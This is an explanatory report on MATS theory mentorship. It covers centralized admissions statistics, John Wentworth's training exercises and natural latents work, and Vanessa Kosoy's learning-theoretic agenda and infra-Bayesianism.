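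In *MATS Models* (2022), Wentworth wrote that "theory skills are the hardest to recognize," especially since would-be theorists usually aren't very good at explaining things. He thought an experimentalist's résumé was usually a decent guide, because ordinary education and jobs provide most of the relevant skills, and that good writing samples were evidence of a good writer. He put his own scholars in teams of three so that he didn't have to find theory, experiment and writing skills in the same person.

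This was one mentor's impression after a single summer, but it points to a weakness in written applications, where a reader may mistake an unclear explanation for an unclear idea. Kosoy's problems partly avoided this because a proof is either right or wrong, however badly its author conveys intuitions. But if they were ordinary problems with precise statements, solving them wouldn't show whether someone could find the right statement in the first place, which was Kosoy's second requirement. Soares and Hebbar's diamond problem tested almost the opposite, since applicants had to make a vague goal precise but didn't have to prove a theorem.

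### The centralized process of 2026

MATS had partly centralized its reviews for Winter 2025-26, and Summer 2026 was the first cohort with a fully centralized process. The May 2026 analysis describes how it worked:

1. Applicants described their background, experience and motivation and chose one or more of five tracks, including Theory. A language model screened out those who clearly fell below a minimum standard. It also recommended streams, though its advice wasn't binding.
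2. Language models then graded the remaining applications against rubrics. For the empirical track, MATS combined the grades into a composite score, and roughly the top 600 applicants moved on.
3. Applicants chose particular streams and listed them in order of preference. The streams reviewed their applicants, invited some to work tests or interviews, and ranked the ones they wanted.
4. MATS offered places to 126 people and put another 63 on a waitlist.

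For Autumn 2026, MATS changed some of the steps and increased the number of tracks to seven. Applicants first submitted a general application and chose their tracks. Those who advanced applied to streams within those tracks and completed track-specific evaluations. After a central review, the remaining candidates took any extra tests required for their chosen streams. Final interviews and offers followed. MATS says theorists go through the same steps as everyone else.

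Applicants can choose as many tracks and streams as they like. MATS compares the second stage to applying to PhD supervisors, which also describes the old system fairly well. But a mathematician who wanted to work with Kosoy in 2023 had to convince only Kosoy, while one who wants to work with Demski now must first pass a general screen.

According to MATS, applicants for the cohort starting in January 2027 had to provide their background, short answers and contact details for two referees in the general application. Referees fill in a form instead of writing a letter, and MATS contacts them only later in the process. Applicants may not use a language model to write any part of the application unless a particular test allows it. MATS itself used language models to grade applications in Summer 2026.

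Central screening is risky for theorists. If an experienced theorist like Wentworth finds theory skill hard to recognize, a language model with a rubric may be even worse at recognizing it. The risk is smaller if the screen removes only hopeless applications. The first stage was mild, with 87% of the people who chose Theory passing it, but the second stage removed far more of them.

### What the theory track looks for

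The theory track's criteria overlap with Kosoy's but are broader. MATS wants serious mathematical maturity, which it judges by demonstrated ability to do hard formal work rather than by academic degree. Its strong candidates have included mathematicians, economic theorists, philosophers who use formal methods, and theorists from physics and computer science. Applicants should be able to direct their own research, reason formally and write clearly about abstract ideas. Ideally, they have already written something MATS can read. Requiring clear writing makes sense for people who will have to publish, but by Wentworth's account it will exclude some good theorists.

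Individual streams add their own requirements. In the singular learning theory stream, publications are the default evidence of research ability, but applicants aren't expected to know the theory already. Those who pass the first round do background reading before the next. Applicants who want to do experimental work also need machine-learning engineering experience.

Another theoretical stream, based in London, asks for a background in mathematics, physics or computer science at the level of a strong undergraduate at a top-20 university, well below what Kosoy asked for. MATS says the stream's mentor would also prefer people who can do productive research without a formal problem statement, an ability Kosoy wanted too.

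According to MATS's *Abram Demski*, Demski's Summer 2026 stream requires scholars to be able to read and write proofs and to have some fluency with probability and expected utility theory, the standard account of how to choose when outcomes are uncertain. He would also like them to know updateless decision theory, in which an agent follows the plan it would have chosen before it learned anything about its situation. He considers it less important that they know logical induction, a method by Benson-Tilsen and his co-authors for assigning probabilities to unproved mathematical claims.

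He also has a rule of thumb: a scholar's fit is roughly proportional to philosophical skill times mathematical skill. Multiplying the two gives quite different results from adding them. Suppose three applicants rate as follows on scales from 0 to 10:

| Applicant | Philosophy | Mathematics | Sum | Product |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Philosopher | 9 | 1 | 10 | 9 |
| Mathematician | 2 | 9 | 11 | 18 |
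| All-rounder | 5 | 5 | 10 | 25 |

The mathematician has the highest sum, but the all-rounder has the highest product without being outstanding at anything. People also raise their product more by improving their weaker skill. One more point in philosophy would add 9 to the mathematician's product, while one more in mathematics would add only 2.

Demski reasons that mathematical and philosophical skills are each of limited use without the other. A philosopher who knows almost no mathematics would probably struggle to produce or evaluate proofs. A mathematician with no philosophy might not understand which assumptions and theorems are useful or interesting, and could spend the whole program proving things that don't bear on whether people can trust an AI system.

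Demski doesn't apply the rule strictly. Multiplying the scores would give a brilliant mathematician with no philosophical skill a zero, but he says such a person could be an OK fit. He also doesn't say how he measures philosophical skill, which is presumably at least as hard to recognize as the theory skills Wentworth wrote about.

### How theory applicants fared in Summer 2026

The composite score for the empirical track gives research skills a weight of 50%, technical execution 35% and soft skills 15%. Mathematics is a fifth of technical execution, or only 7% of the total, while machine-learning engineering counts for 17.5%. Philosophical skill isn't a separate component. This may be reasonable for empirical streams, but it would be a strange way to choose scholars for Demski. The analysis contains no corresponding formula for theory.

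The composite score predicted the streams' choices moderately well. Among all empirical applicants, those ranked by a stream outscored those ranked by none in about 82% of pairwise comparisons. Much of this is because people with low scores rarely reached the streams. Among applicants who did reach them, the figure was 68%.

MATS's *B1 — How many applicants made it to each stage?* gives the results by track:

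| Stage | Theory | Empirical | All applicants |
|---|---|---|---|
| Applied | 687 | 1,683 | 2,203 |
| Passed the first screen | 600 | 1,592 | 1,991 |
| Reached the streams | 229 | 638 | 804 |
| Ranked by at least one stream | 75 | 147 | 189 |
| Received an offer | 36 | 107 | 126 |

Theory looks slightly harder to get into than Empirical, with 5.2% of applicants receiving offers, compared with 6.4%. A smaller share of theory applicants reached the streams. Those who did were more likely than empirical applicants to get onto a stream's list (33% against 23%), but only 48% of those on a list received an offer, compared with 73% for Empirical. One possible reason is that theory streams had fewer places for the applicants they liked.

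The table doesn't show how many scholars the theory streams took, because applicants could choose several tracks. Only 19 of the 126 offers went to people who had not chosen Empirical, so at least 17 of the 36 theory applicants with offers must also have chosen Empirical. Some of them probably ended up in empirical streams.

Empirical interpretability streams also wanted mathematical skill. In MATS's *A6 — Per-stream-cluster attribute profiles*, it was the strongest predictor of whether those streams would rank an applicant. Theory streams may therefore have to compete with them for some of the same applicants. The comparison covers only streams open to empirical applicants, so it has no equivalent result for streams that took only theorists.

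A reference from someone at an AI safety organization was the best sign, among all types of reference, that a stream would rank the applicant. This may disadvantage some theorists, since a mathematician or philosopher new to the field is unlikely to have such a referee.

Of the 108 people who accepted offers, 37% joined the stream they had listed first and 61% joined one of their top three, according to MATS's *B2 — Stream–applicant matching*. Another 17% joined a stream they hadn't listed, often because they hadn't submitted a list. The figures aren't broken down by track. Applicants who wanted agent foundations had few alternatives, so a second or third choice could have meant a different kind of research.

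### Do applications predict performance?

MATS's *C2 — What application features predict mentor-eval scores?* compares what was known about scholars when they applied with the ratings their mentors gave them during the program. The application information included education, coding scores and, in the later cohorts, reviewers' grades for things like publications and research independence. Together, these explained 8% of the variation in ratings in Winter 2024-25, 34% in Summer 2025 and 26% in Winter 2025-26, leaving most of the variation unexplained in every cohort. The headline figure of "<25%" is too low for the last two cohorts.

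That may not be true of theorists. Each cohort's sample had only 55 to 67 scholars, most of them probably doing experiments, and MATS didn't analyze theorists separately. A test like Kosoy's might predict more for theorists, because solving hard mathematics problems is closer to their daily work than a general programming test is to an experimentalist's. But it might also predict less, because mentors give their ratings after ten weeks, when they may not yet know whether a theorist's definitions are any good.

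Mentors rate scholars on domain skill, research execution, knowledge of AI safety and commitment to the mission, but the four ratings are so closely correlated that they mostly reflect one overall impression. That would make it hard to detect someone with Demski's lopsided profile, excellent at mathematics but poor at philosophy.

Average ratings stayed between 7.2 and 7.5 out of 10 from Summer 2024 through Winter 2025-26, so the partial centralization that winter made no visible difference. No ratings were available for Summer 2026 when the analysis was published, so the effect of full centralization on theorists and everyone else is unknown.

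## How did John Wentworth's stream train its scholars?

John Wentworth trained his scholars mainly through short exercises, most of which they did in pairs or small groups. He tried them out in Summer 2022 and made them into a six-week online course that autumn. Each exercise trained a skill he used in his own research, such as turning a hunch into a mathematical statement.

### The research behind the training

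Wentworth's natural abstraction hypothesis matters for alignment because people could tell an AI what they want much more easily if it already had concepts like theirs. Two facts suggest that it might. A child can learn a new word from a handful of examples, so must already have a short list of things the word might mean. Different neural networks also tend to develop similar internal representations. In *Natural Latents*, Wentworth and Lorell (2025) cite both facts and then ask when one mind can be sure that its concepts translate into another's.

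Their standard example is a biased die. In *(Approximately) Deterministic Natural Latents*, someone rolls the die 1,000 times and then another 1,000 times. The bias is all that connects the two batches, so anyone who knows it learns nothing more about the second batch from the first. Someone who doesn't know the bias can estimate it from either batch. If the die lands on six a quarter of the time, the estimate for sixes is typically off by about 1.4 percentage points. The batches have to be large because a single roll would reveal very little about the bias.

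A variable that nobody observes directly, like the bias, is called a latent. For two sets of observations $X_1$ and $X_2$, a latent $\Lambda$ is natural if it meets two conditions:

$$P[X_1, X_2 \mid \Lambda] = P[X_1 \mid \Lambda]\,P[X_2 \mid \Lambda] \qquad \text{(mediation)}$$

$$\Lambda = f_1(X_1) = f_2(X_2) \qquad \text{(redundancy)}$$

Mediation means the observations are independent once $\Lambda$ is known. Redundancy means either set of observations alone is enough to work out $\Lambda$. Both conditions usually hold only approximately, and Wentworth and Lorell measure the errors in bits.

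Their main theorem concerns two agents, Alice and Bob, who make the same predictions about $X_1$ and $X_2$ but may explain them with different latents. Each agent's latent must satisfy mediation. If Alice's latent is also redundant, Bob's latent always contains enough information to work out Alice's. This is because any information that appears in both $X_1$ and $X_2$ must have passed through whatever connects them, and Bob's latent accounts for the whole connection.

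The converse has a short proof. Suppose Alice wants her latent to be translatable whatever latent Bob uses. Bob could use $X_1$ as his latent, which is clumsy but satisfies mediation, so Alice's latent must be computable from $X_1$. He could also use $X_2$, so her latent must be computable from $X_2$ as well. These two requirements are the redundancy condition.

The result about translation holds, but it doesn't establish the hypothesis. It requires the agents to already agree on their predictions and on how to divide the world into $X_1$ and $X_2$, and many pairs of observations have no natural latent. Wentworth and Lorell argue informally that a system with limited bandwidth will tend to use natural latents because they are the smallest summaries that suffice. Experiments are still needed to determine whether a particular AI does so.

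A related conjecture caused more trouble. Wentworth and Lorell also had a looser, "stochastic" definition, under which the observations don't have to determine the latent's exact value. One reader's example was a mirror that fogs up and skin that gets goosebumps, depending on the temperature. If both change at about the same temperature, the mirror reveals nearly everything about the temperature that the skin could, but neither reveals its exact value. The example also has a stricter, "deterministic" latent, which is whether the temperature is above the point where they change. Wentworth and Lorell conjectured that whenever an approximate stochastic latent exists, an approximate deterministic one does too.

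In April 2025, Wentworth and Lorell offered $500 for a proof, then announced their own that August in *(∃ Stochastic Natural Latent) Implies (∃ Deterministic Natural Latent)*, where ∃ means "there exists". They expected it to be the foundation for nearly all their later work on natural latents. But Jeremy Gillen and Alfred Harwood found an invalid step, which Wentworth and Lorell couldn't repair.

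In August 2026, after about a month of work with language models, Lorell published a new proof that a computer had checked in the Lean language. The proof guarantees a deterministic latent whose total error is at most 1,771 times that of the stochastic one. Other people soon helped reduce the constant to 96, which is still large. With a stochastic error of 0.01 bits, it guarantees only that the deterministic error is below 0.96 bits, nearly as much uncertainty as a coin flip. Lorell expects the true constant to be around 2 and wants a simpler proof that people can learn from. The translation theorem did not depend on the failed proof because it uses the deterministic definition.

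Scholars in 2022 had a less developed version of the theory, and much of their training would have suited other research agendas just as well.

### A theorist, an experimentalist and a "distillitator"

Each of Wentworth's three-person teams in Summer 2022 had a theorist, an experimentalist and a "distillitator", a blend of "distiller" and "facilitator". The distillitator helped the theorist put an idea into words and then wrote it up for others. The roles were loose, and Wentworth encouraged everyone to do some of everything. The experimentalist, for example, had to write the code only if nobody else was doing it.

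*MATS Models* gives several arguments for this arrangement, one of which concerns the information researchers need to choose between theories. Picking the right theory out of a million takes about 20 bits, and an experiment with a yes-or-no result supplies at most one bit. Wentworth therefore wanted experiments that reveal a lot about a system at once, including things nobody thought to ask about. But collecting data blindly won't work. A system with 300 on-off features has more possible states than there are atoms in the observable universe, so researchers need a theory to decide where to look.

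Wentworth's example is the transistor, which came out of repeated rounds of theory and experiment. The example fits his team model well, since the theorist John Bardeen and the experimentalist Walter Brattain worked on it together. But it is only one success, and the argument about information shows only that research needs both theory and experiment. One person could do both, though Wentworth thinks such people are rare. The argument is also weaker for the parts of agent foundations where it isn't clear what anyone would measure.

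The facilitator's job comes from an idea that Wentworth attributes to Nate Soares, though he hadn't checked whether Soares would endorse his version. The idea is that the hard step in theoretical work is turning a vague intuition into a precise argument, and that at most two people can take part in it. The theorist has the intuition, and the facilitator asks for examples, repeats the idea back and checks that both have the same thing in mind. The facilitator must not suggest solutions or point out how the idea might fail, because a half-formed intuition is fragile and the theorist may replace it with the facilitator's idea without noticing.

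Anyone who has been talked over while working out an idea will recognize the problem. But if the facilitator follows the rule and keeps quiet about a fatal flaw on the first day, the team may waste a week. The rule probably works best for a single conversation, with criticism to follow once the idea is written down.

Wentworth bases his argument for teams of three on a rule of thumb, for which he offers no data. He thinks that at most three people can actively work on the same thing at once, that a fourth usually ends up watching, and that groups of five start to split up. This fits awkwardly with the two-person rule, because the experimentalist in a team of three would have nothing to do during the hardest theoretical step.

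The teams had only three weeks of training, but Wentworth thought it would take about a year to produce researchers with skills like his. Trainees would need much more technical knowledge, as well as practice on problems that everyone else had failed to solve. He had spent at least a month each on several of these, including the Collatz conjecture, factoring integers quickly and beating the financial markets. He believed the practice worked only if people were really trying to solve the problem, since that would force them to look for a deep insight instead of applying standard tools.

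### Six weeks online

A participant named Rohan recorded the next cohort's course day by day in *Content and Takeaways from SERI MATS Training Program with John Wentworth*. Participants met online four days a week, usually for about an hour and occasionally for two.

Week 1 began with introductions. On the first day, participants paired up, found something about alignment they disagreed on and discussed it for about ten minutes, then changed partners and looked for a new disagreement. Rohan realized that the exercise required having one's own opinions about alignment, and had few so far.

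The second session was the alignment game tree. Two or three people open a shared document, and one of them lists as many alignment proposals as possible. The others write objections underneath, the proposer adds fixes under the objections, and so on. They try to cover many proposals rather than follow one to the end. A made-up branch might look like this:

- Two AIs debate, and a person judges.
  - The judge may believe a persuasive argument that is false.
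    - The debaters narrow their dispute to one step, so the judge has to check only that step.
      - The judge may be unable to check even one step.

Wentworth had used the game tree in Summer 2022 with about 15 people in one document. Many of them complained that it was unmanageable, although he found it "delightfully chaotic".

Wentworth believes newcomers waste years on dead ends and hopes the exercise will lead them sooner to the problems that keep recurring. His main example is ontology identification, the problem of finding the things people care about within an AI's own model of the world. He says that he, Paul Christiano and Scott Garrabrant arrived at it by different routes. That is some evidence that the problem is central, but all three worked in a small field where people read each other's work. Wentworth's own research also addresses this problem, so scholars who converge on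 it under his guidance may be following him.

The third session was the hypercomputer exercise. Participants imagine a USB stick that runs any program and returns the output within microseconds, however many steps the program takes. They then write a program for one of several tasks, such as:

- finding the parts of a neural network that represent human concepts, and saying which concepts they are
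- working out what goals a bacterium has, if any, from a low-level description of it
- building a model of the world from data, then agreeing with a copy trained on different data on one object that neither can see directly
- carrying out English instructions as the user meant them, after a reasonable number of questions

Wentworth recommended choosing a task that seemed moderately confusing. The program for the task has to work in situations very different from its training data. Participants can write it in pseudocode and leave a function blank as long as they write down what it should do. Working out what information goes into that function and what comes out is also useful. The exercise assumes unlimited computing power, so running time doesn't matter and the blanks mark problems nobody knows how to solve even in principle. Soares and Hebbar's diamond problem works in much the same way.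 Rohan couldn't think of a concrete way to start any of the programs and so never reached the point where the exercise might have helped.

For the week's last exercise, Wentworth put a curved toy-car track on a table and marked a line on the floor along which a metal ball would land after rolling off the track. Groups of two or three had to say how far along the line to place a cup to catch the ball. They could ask for measurements, and Wentworth tested each guess. The aim was to succeed in as few tries as possible, ideally one.

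A simple school-physics calculation overestimates how far the ball travels. Suppose, for illustration, that the ball starts 25 cm above the end of the track, leaves it horizontally and then falls 75 cm to the floor. If all the energy from the first drop went into forward motion, the ball would land $2\sqrt{0.25 \times 0.75} \approx 0.87$ meters away. But some of the energy goes into spin, which reduces the distance to about 0.73 meters for a solid ball rolling on a flat surface, and friction or a wobbly track would reduce it further. Someone who trusted the first formula would miss the cup by at least 13 cm. A group can do better by measuring the ball's speed as it leaves the track, because that speed already reflects all of these effects.

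In week 2, which was about experiments, participants read Hebbar's *Information Loss --> Basin flatness* and trained a small network to recognize handwritten digits. Hebbar wrote the post under Evan Hubinger, with feedback from Wentworth. It is about why you can often change a trained network's parameters in many directions without making it do worse on its training data. For each input, the "behavioral gradient" records how the output would respond to a small change in each parameter. A network with 1,000 parameters and 100 unrelated gradients has about 900 directions in which the parameters are free to change. If the network ignores some differences between inputs, the gradients overlap and might rule out only 60 directions, leaving 940 free.

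The main task was to measure this in the digit network. Participants could calculate the eigenvalues of the Hessian, a matrix that describes how sharply the error curves in each direction. An eigenvalue near zero indicates a nearly flat direction. Alternatively, they could analyze the behavioral gradients. In the next session, they read abstracts of experimental papers and suggested ways the researchers might not have measured what they thought they had. On the last day, they ran more experiments to find out what their own earlier results had actually measured.

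In week 3, which covered writing, participants read a technical text and stopped after every sentence to think of a concrete example. They began with Brouwer's fixed-point theorem, which implies that every continuous map from a disk to itself leaves at least one point in place. For example, rotating a disk doesn't move its center. In the summer version, a partner had to keep complaining that the examples were too vague, and Wentworth reported that "approximately 100% of people" weren't annoying enough about it.

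Each participant then chose a mathematical idea just beyond their understanding and spent the rest of the week learning it and writing an explanation. Partners read the drafts and described what they pictured, so that writers could compare it with what they had meant. Rohan considered the explanation one of the best assignments in the course but didn't finish it. Rohan also missed the last session, on how to open a post, which fell on Thanksgiving.

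**Week 4: theory.** The week began with an essay by Andrew Critch on boundaries, the divisions between an agent and the rest of the world, such as a cell's membrane. AI might be safer if it respected boundaries, but someone would first have to define them. The session went as follows:

1. In groups of two or three, spend about ten minutes writing a precise definition of a boundary, with as few assumptions as possible.
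2. Compare the groups' definitions for about five minutes.
3. Choose one definition for everyone to work on, and make it more precise or find mistakes in it.
4. Define power or control mathematically, since the group's notion of a boundary relied on it.
5. Work out what the definition implies for a "boxed" AI, which acts on the world only through approved channels.
6. Ask what would go wrong if people relied heavily on the definition.

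One possible first attempt, not from the course, is to call $B$ a boundary if the inside and the outside are independent given $B$, which is the mediation condition again. This fits a cell fairly well but also fits a rock, so it can't be the whole definition if only agents are supposed to have boundaries. Nobody in Rohan's session thought they had found the right definition either, but Rohan enjoyed the exercise and found it easier than expected to come up with interesting ideas.

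The next two sessions gave participants more practice with definitions. In one, they had ten minutes per concept to think of examples they had never considered, while a partner asked them to be more concrete. In the other, they asked what could change in an example while it still fit the definition, and what kind of mathematical object the definition described. The week ended with the conjecture workshop.

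In week 5, which covered strategy, participants played the game tree again, this time after reading some of Eliezer Yudkowsky's arguments for pessimism and Wentworth's criticisms of popular proposals. They looked for failures that recurred across many proposals.

The next day, they looked for everyday evidence about alignment strategies. Wentworth compared debate between AIs to jury trials and took juries' mistakes as a bad sign for debate. Rohan was inclined to agree but wanted to hear the best argument for debate first. The analogy is loose, since jurors usually hear a case once and can't make the lawyers check each other's claims step by step.

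Participants also thought up instruments that would do for alignment what the microscope did for biology, and then spent an hour writing down everything they knew about alignment or agency. Rohan got little out of the instrument exercise but planned to repeat the writing exercise.

In week 6, participants answered questions about which problems in the field mattered most and what they could do about them. They formed groups, made plans and presented them to Wentworth for feedback. The course ended with a question-and-answer session. Rohan found it hard to make a good plan without knowing how to divide time between learning and research.

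### A party for ten people

The conjecture exercise was the part of the course most like Wentworth's own work. One person starts with an intuition and tries to turn it into a mathematical claim, while a partner helps without steering.

1. **Tell a story.** Wentworth wants ten people in one room on a particular night. Each could be doing many other things, so there is an enormous number of ways the evening could go, and he wants one of them.
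2. **Make a claim about the story.** His actions have to work together. If half of the invitations give a different time or place, the party fails. In both of these steps, the facilitator asks for a physical example whenever something sounds abstract.
3. **Make the claim general.** To steer part of the world into a small set of states, a system's actions must consistently "point in the same direction". The facilitator has the claim repeated slowly, gives each important thing in it a name and asks what kind of thing it is.
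4. **Make it formal.** Let $X$ be the state of the world that night and $P'[X]$ the distribution over states in which the party succeeds. The claim is that many of the actions must be near the top of the available options when ranked by $\mathbb{E}[\log P'[X]]$, the average score of the states they lead to.
5. **Wiggle it.** Change whatever the mathematics allows to change and see whether the story allows it too, and then the reverse. If anything is still vague, start again from the first step.

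A calculation shows how much the actions have to achieve. The following numbers are only an illustration. Suppose each guest would turn up by chance one time in 1,000, independently of the others. All ten would turn up with a probability of $(1/1000)^{10} = 10^{-30}$, so making the party certain would take

$$\log_2 10^{30} \approx 100 \text{ bits}$$

of steering, or about ten bits per guest. If every guest who gets the right invitation comes with a probability of 90%, ten correct invitations supply about 98 bits and give a 35% chance of a full party. If five of them have the wrong date, and those guests turn up only by chance, the other five still supply 49 bits. But half the steering doesn't produce half a chance of success. The probability of getting all ten falls below one in a quadrillion.

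The last step should reveal problems in the formal claim. One is that, unlike the story, the claim doesn't leave the number of actions open. A single message to a group chat could bring all ten guests, so the party might need just one good action instead of many. Another is that $P'$, read literally, gives every failed party a probability of zero, and the logarithm of zero is minus infinity. Any action that leaves the slightest chance of failure then scores minus infinity, which makes nearly all realistic actions equally bad. A second version could give failures a small positive probability and count bits of steering instead of actions.

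### What participants found hard

Rohan found the conjecture workshop exciting but couldn't quickly think of a suitable conjecture, and ended up working with a statement that didn't really make sense. In a comment on Rohan's record, Wentworth said this was the only workshop he had designed wrong in some way other than allowing too little time. A conjecture needs some properties to assume and others to derive. Many participants had only defined an intuitive concept, without making any claim about it. Wentworth had run the workshop before with people chosen differently, and they had needed different help.

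The boundary statement above, "The inside and the outside are independent given $B$", is only a definition. It becomes a conjecture if someone adds that the outside can never contain more information about the inside than $B$ does. This conjecture is true and has a standard proof in information theory. A facilitator who is careful not to steer might let a partner stop at the definition, but asking "what follows from that?" would help without adding any ideas.

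The experiments were the other main difficulty. Rohan and several others didn't get very far with them, and Rohan came away preferring theory and writing. Wentworth later pointed people to a lecture series on applied linear algebra that he had shaped partly around this group's confusion. He also agreed that many of the exercises had needed more time, and another participant remembered struggling with the same ones.

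These accounts are useful for anyone who wants to run the course, but they are weak evidence that the training worked. They come from one participant's detailed record, a brief comment from another and the mentor's reflections. There was no comparison group, and nobody tested the participants before and after. Wentworth said that people who did each workshop once reported getting a lot out of it, but he didn't know whether any of the skills lasted.

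### What the scholars produced

The clearest example of the stream's research is *Broad Basins and Data Compression*, which scholars wrote under Wentworth during the Summer 2022 research sprint. One author was called Thomas, almost certainly Thomas Larsen, who was in the stream that summer. The team spent eight days trying to make a popular argument precise. According to the argument, a network that compresses its training data needs fewer parameters to store it. The remaining parameters can vary freely, so the solution lies in a broad, flat basin, where many nearby settings work equally well.

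They tested it on tiny networks that learned XOR, a rule with only four data points that outputs 1 if exactly one of its two inputs is 1. After each of 150 training runs, Thomas counted the Hessian eigenvalues close to zero to measure how many directions were flat. The team expected most runs to end in basins with the most flat directions possible, since those should attract the most starting points. Instead, the most common number was slightly lower, and wider networks reached the maximum less often. One explanation they suggested was that there might be more of the slightly narrower basins.

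The second half of the post proposes measuring compression by how much training narrows the range of solutions a network might reach. The authors wrote that probably none of their progress was new to specialists, but in eight days they produced a clear prediction and a result that contradicted it.

One reader objected that counting flat directions ignores the basin's walls. A ball rolling around at random is less likely to fall into a narrow hole with a flat bottom than into a wide bowl that slopes down to a point. Another problem is that the Hessian can't distinguish between some basins of very different widths. For example, in a model with one parameter $w$, the errors $w^4$ and $w^6$ both have a second derivative of zero at $w = 0$, so both count as one flat direction. But for $w$ between −1 and 1, $w^4$ is below 0.0001 for 10% of values, while $w^6$ is below it for about 22%.

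Singular learning theory does distinguish them. Its learning coefficient $\lambda$ is 1/4 for the first and 1/6 for the second, and the broader basin has the lower value. A commenter on *Why I stopped being into basin broadness* used this point to argue that the original intuition was broadly right but needed better mathematics. In later experiments on the Pythia language models, estimates based on the learning coefficient were closely related to how far a model could be compressed, which is roughly what Wentworth's scholars had hoped to show.

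Larsen also wrote an explanation of the neural tangent kernel with Jeremy Gillen, who later helped find the flaw in Wentworth and Lorell's proof. The kernel measures how much training a network on one input changes its output on another:

$$K(x, x') = \nabla f(x) \cdot \nabla f(x')$$

Here $\nabla f(x)$ is the behavioral gradient from the second week of the course. If $K$ is large and positive, raising the output for $x$ also raises it for $x'$, so the kernel helps predict how a network will generalize. LessWrong's *MATS Program* lists the post and a proposal that the pair wrote with a third author to test a definition of an agent from Vanessa Kosoy's agenda. It doesn't name a mentor for either, but it was probably Wentworth, since Larsen was in his stream.

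Chan, Lang and Jenner (2023) wrote the best-known review of Wentworth's research, *Natural Abstractions*, though it isn't clear whether any of them was a scholar in his stream. They broke the agenda down into separate claims, wrote formal proofs of some of its theorems and criticized its progress, methods and relevance to alignment. This is the sort of work Wentworth wanted from a distillitator. He largely accepted their complaint that several central claims lacked theoretical support. He admitted that he had been overexcited about one of them and had relied on intuitions from physics to conclude that natural abstractions would usually be simple, low-dimensional summaries.

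## How did Vanessa Kosoy's stream work, and what did its scholars produce?

Vanessa Kosoy's scholars learned by working on her research program. They joined a weekly video call with her. Each scholar typically took an idea she had sketched and worked it out in a public post. One scholar wrote a long criticism of the program, and another got a long-term position working on it.

### From AIXI to a theory of agents

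Kosoy wants to turn the informal idea of an agent into a mathematical definition. In an interview with Will Petillo, she described an agent as a system that has goals, learns sophisticated models of the world it is part of, and uses those models to make long-term plans. People fit this description, and intelligent aliens would too.

Kosoy starts from AIXI, Marcus Hutter's model of a perfect agent. AIXI treats every computer program as a hypothesis about how the world works, assigns higher probability to shorter ones, and takes the actions with the highest expected reward. No computer could run it, partly because some programs never finish and there is no general way to tell which. AIXI also assumes that the outside world is simpler than the agent. Much of the learning-theoretic agenda is an attempt to fix problems like these.

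Kosoy told Petillo that the theory could make AI safer in several ways. If researchers ever have a good theory of deep learning, the method behind today's neural networks, they could combine it with a theory of agents and prove things about real systems. They might also design new algorithms they understand from the start. Failing that, they could prove that a simple algorithm is safe and build practical ones by analogy. Engineers designed deep Q-learning by analogy with an older method that has a mathematical theory.

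Kosoy doesn't object to experiments, but she thinks a trend measured in today's models can stop holding without warning if nobody knows what causes it. Her plan also needs time, and she told Petillo that AI capable of threatening human survival was probably several decades away. She said this was the only reason she was less pessimistic than others at MIRI.

### Regret and realizability

Regret is the gap between an agent's score and the best possible score in its environment. Learning theorists call a set of hypotheses learnable if an agent that lives long enough can bring its average regret close to zero, whichever hypothesis is true. The game with two buttons, where a wrong first press is final, isn't learnable. Matolcsi (2023) explains in *Performance guarantees in classical learning theory and infra-Bayesianism* that slot machines are learnable, because the player can mostly use the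 machine with the best average so far and try the others less and less often.

These results depend on realizability, the assumption that the true environment is one of the agent's hypotheses. In a 2021 interview on the podcast AXRP, Kosoy explained that a limited agent can't count on this because the real world is more complex than any model the agent could hold, and it also contains the agent. You can't have a perfect model of yourself, because if someone told you exactly what you were about to do, you could do the opposite. Adding more hypotheses doesn't solve the problem. Gelb (2025) points out in *What is Inadequate about Bayesianism for AI Alignment* that no agent can include every possible environment in its prior.

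An agent with plenty of hypotheses might still do well in a world that matches none of them, but Matolcsi found a counterexample. Suppose the agent sees a 0 or a 1 in each round and loses a point whenever it takes a certain bad action. All of its hypotheses are slot machines, so they predict that each observation is independent of the ones before. The agent follows this rule:

- Take the bad action as long as the observations alternate between 0 and 1.
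- After the first break in the pattern, take the good action forever.

If any of the hypotheses is true, the chance of seeing 20 alternating observations is at most about one in a million, so the rule has very low regret. But in a world where the observations always alternate, the agent takes the bad action forever. Matolcsi admitted that the example felt contrived, since it isn't clear why anyone would build such an agent. But it does prove that low regret on the hypotheses doesn't guarantee good behavior outside them.

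### Preparing for the worst

Infra-Bayesianism is Kosoy's answer to this problem. An ordinary Bayesian hypothesis is a probability distribution, which assigns a probability to everything that might happen. An infra-Bayesian hypothesis is a convex set of distributions, meaning that any mixture of two members is also a member. With only two possible outcomes, such a set is a range of probabilities.

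This lets an agent know one thing about the world without making predictions about the rest. In an example like one Kosoy gave on AXRP, the world is an endless sequence of bits, and the hypothesis is that every even-numbered bit is zero. The set contains every distribution for which this is true, whatever happens to the odd-numbered bits. A Bayesian could average over all these distributions, but the result would be a single distribution that also makes definite predictions about the odd bits. Those predictions may be badly wrong if the odd bits come from a process too complex for the agent to compute.

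The agent then chooses the action with the highest worst-case expected payoff. Suppose it knows only that option A pays 1 with a probability between 0.3 and 0.6, while option B always pays 0.4. A Bayesian who considers every probability in the range equally likely expects 0.45 from A and takes it. An infra-Bayesian takes B, because A's expected payoff could be as low as 0.3.

If A's true probability is 0.5, the infra-Bayesian loses 0.1 per round by being cautious. But an infra-Bayesian agent has many hypotheses and can learn which hold. Suppose one hypothesis is that A's probability is always between 0.45 and 0.6. If that's true, A guarantees at least 0.45, and an agent that always takes B has a regret of 0.05 per round. To keep its regret low under every hypothesis, the infra-Bayesian agent has to try A often enough to learn whether this one is true.

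Matolcsi describes the worst case as a malevolent opponent, Murphy, who knows the agent's strategy and can do anything the hypothesis allows. If one of the agent's sets contains the real environment, a successful learner eventually does about as well as the best strategy against Murphy. Kosoy proved that this kind of learning is possible for a broad class of hypotheses with finitely many states. Her result requires that the agent can get from any state to any other, whatever Murphy does, which rules out irreversible mistakes.

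Economists and decision theorists already used sets of probability distributions, as Kosoy said in AXRP's *Infra-Bayesian Physicalism with Vanessa Kosoy* (2022). In *Forecasting using incomplete models* (2017), she had used them to predict sequences. In 2020, she and Alex Appel began to publish a much more general theory. They needed it partly because the obvious way to learn from evidence, updating every distribution in the set, can make an agent abandon its own plans.

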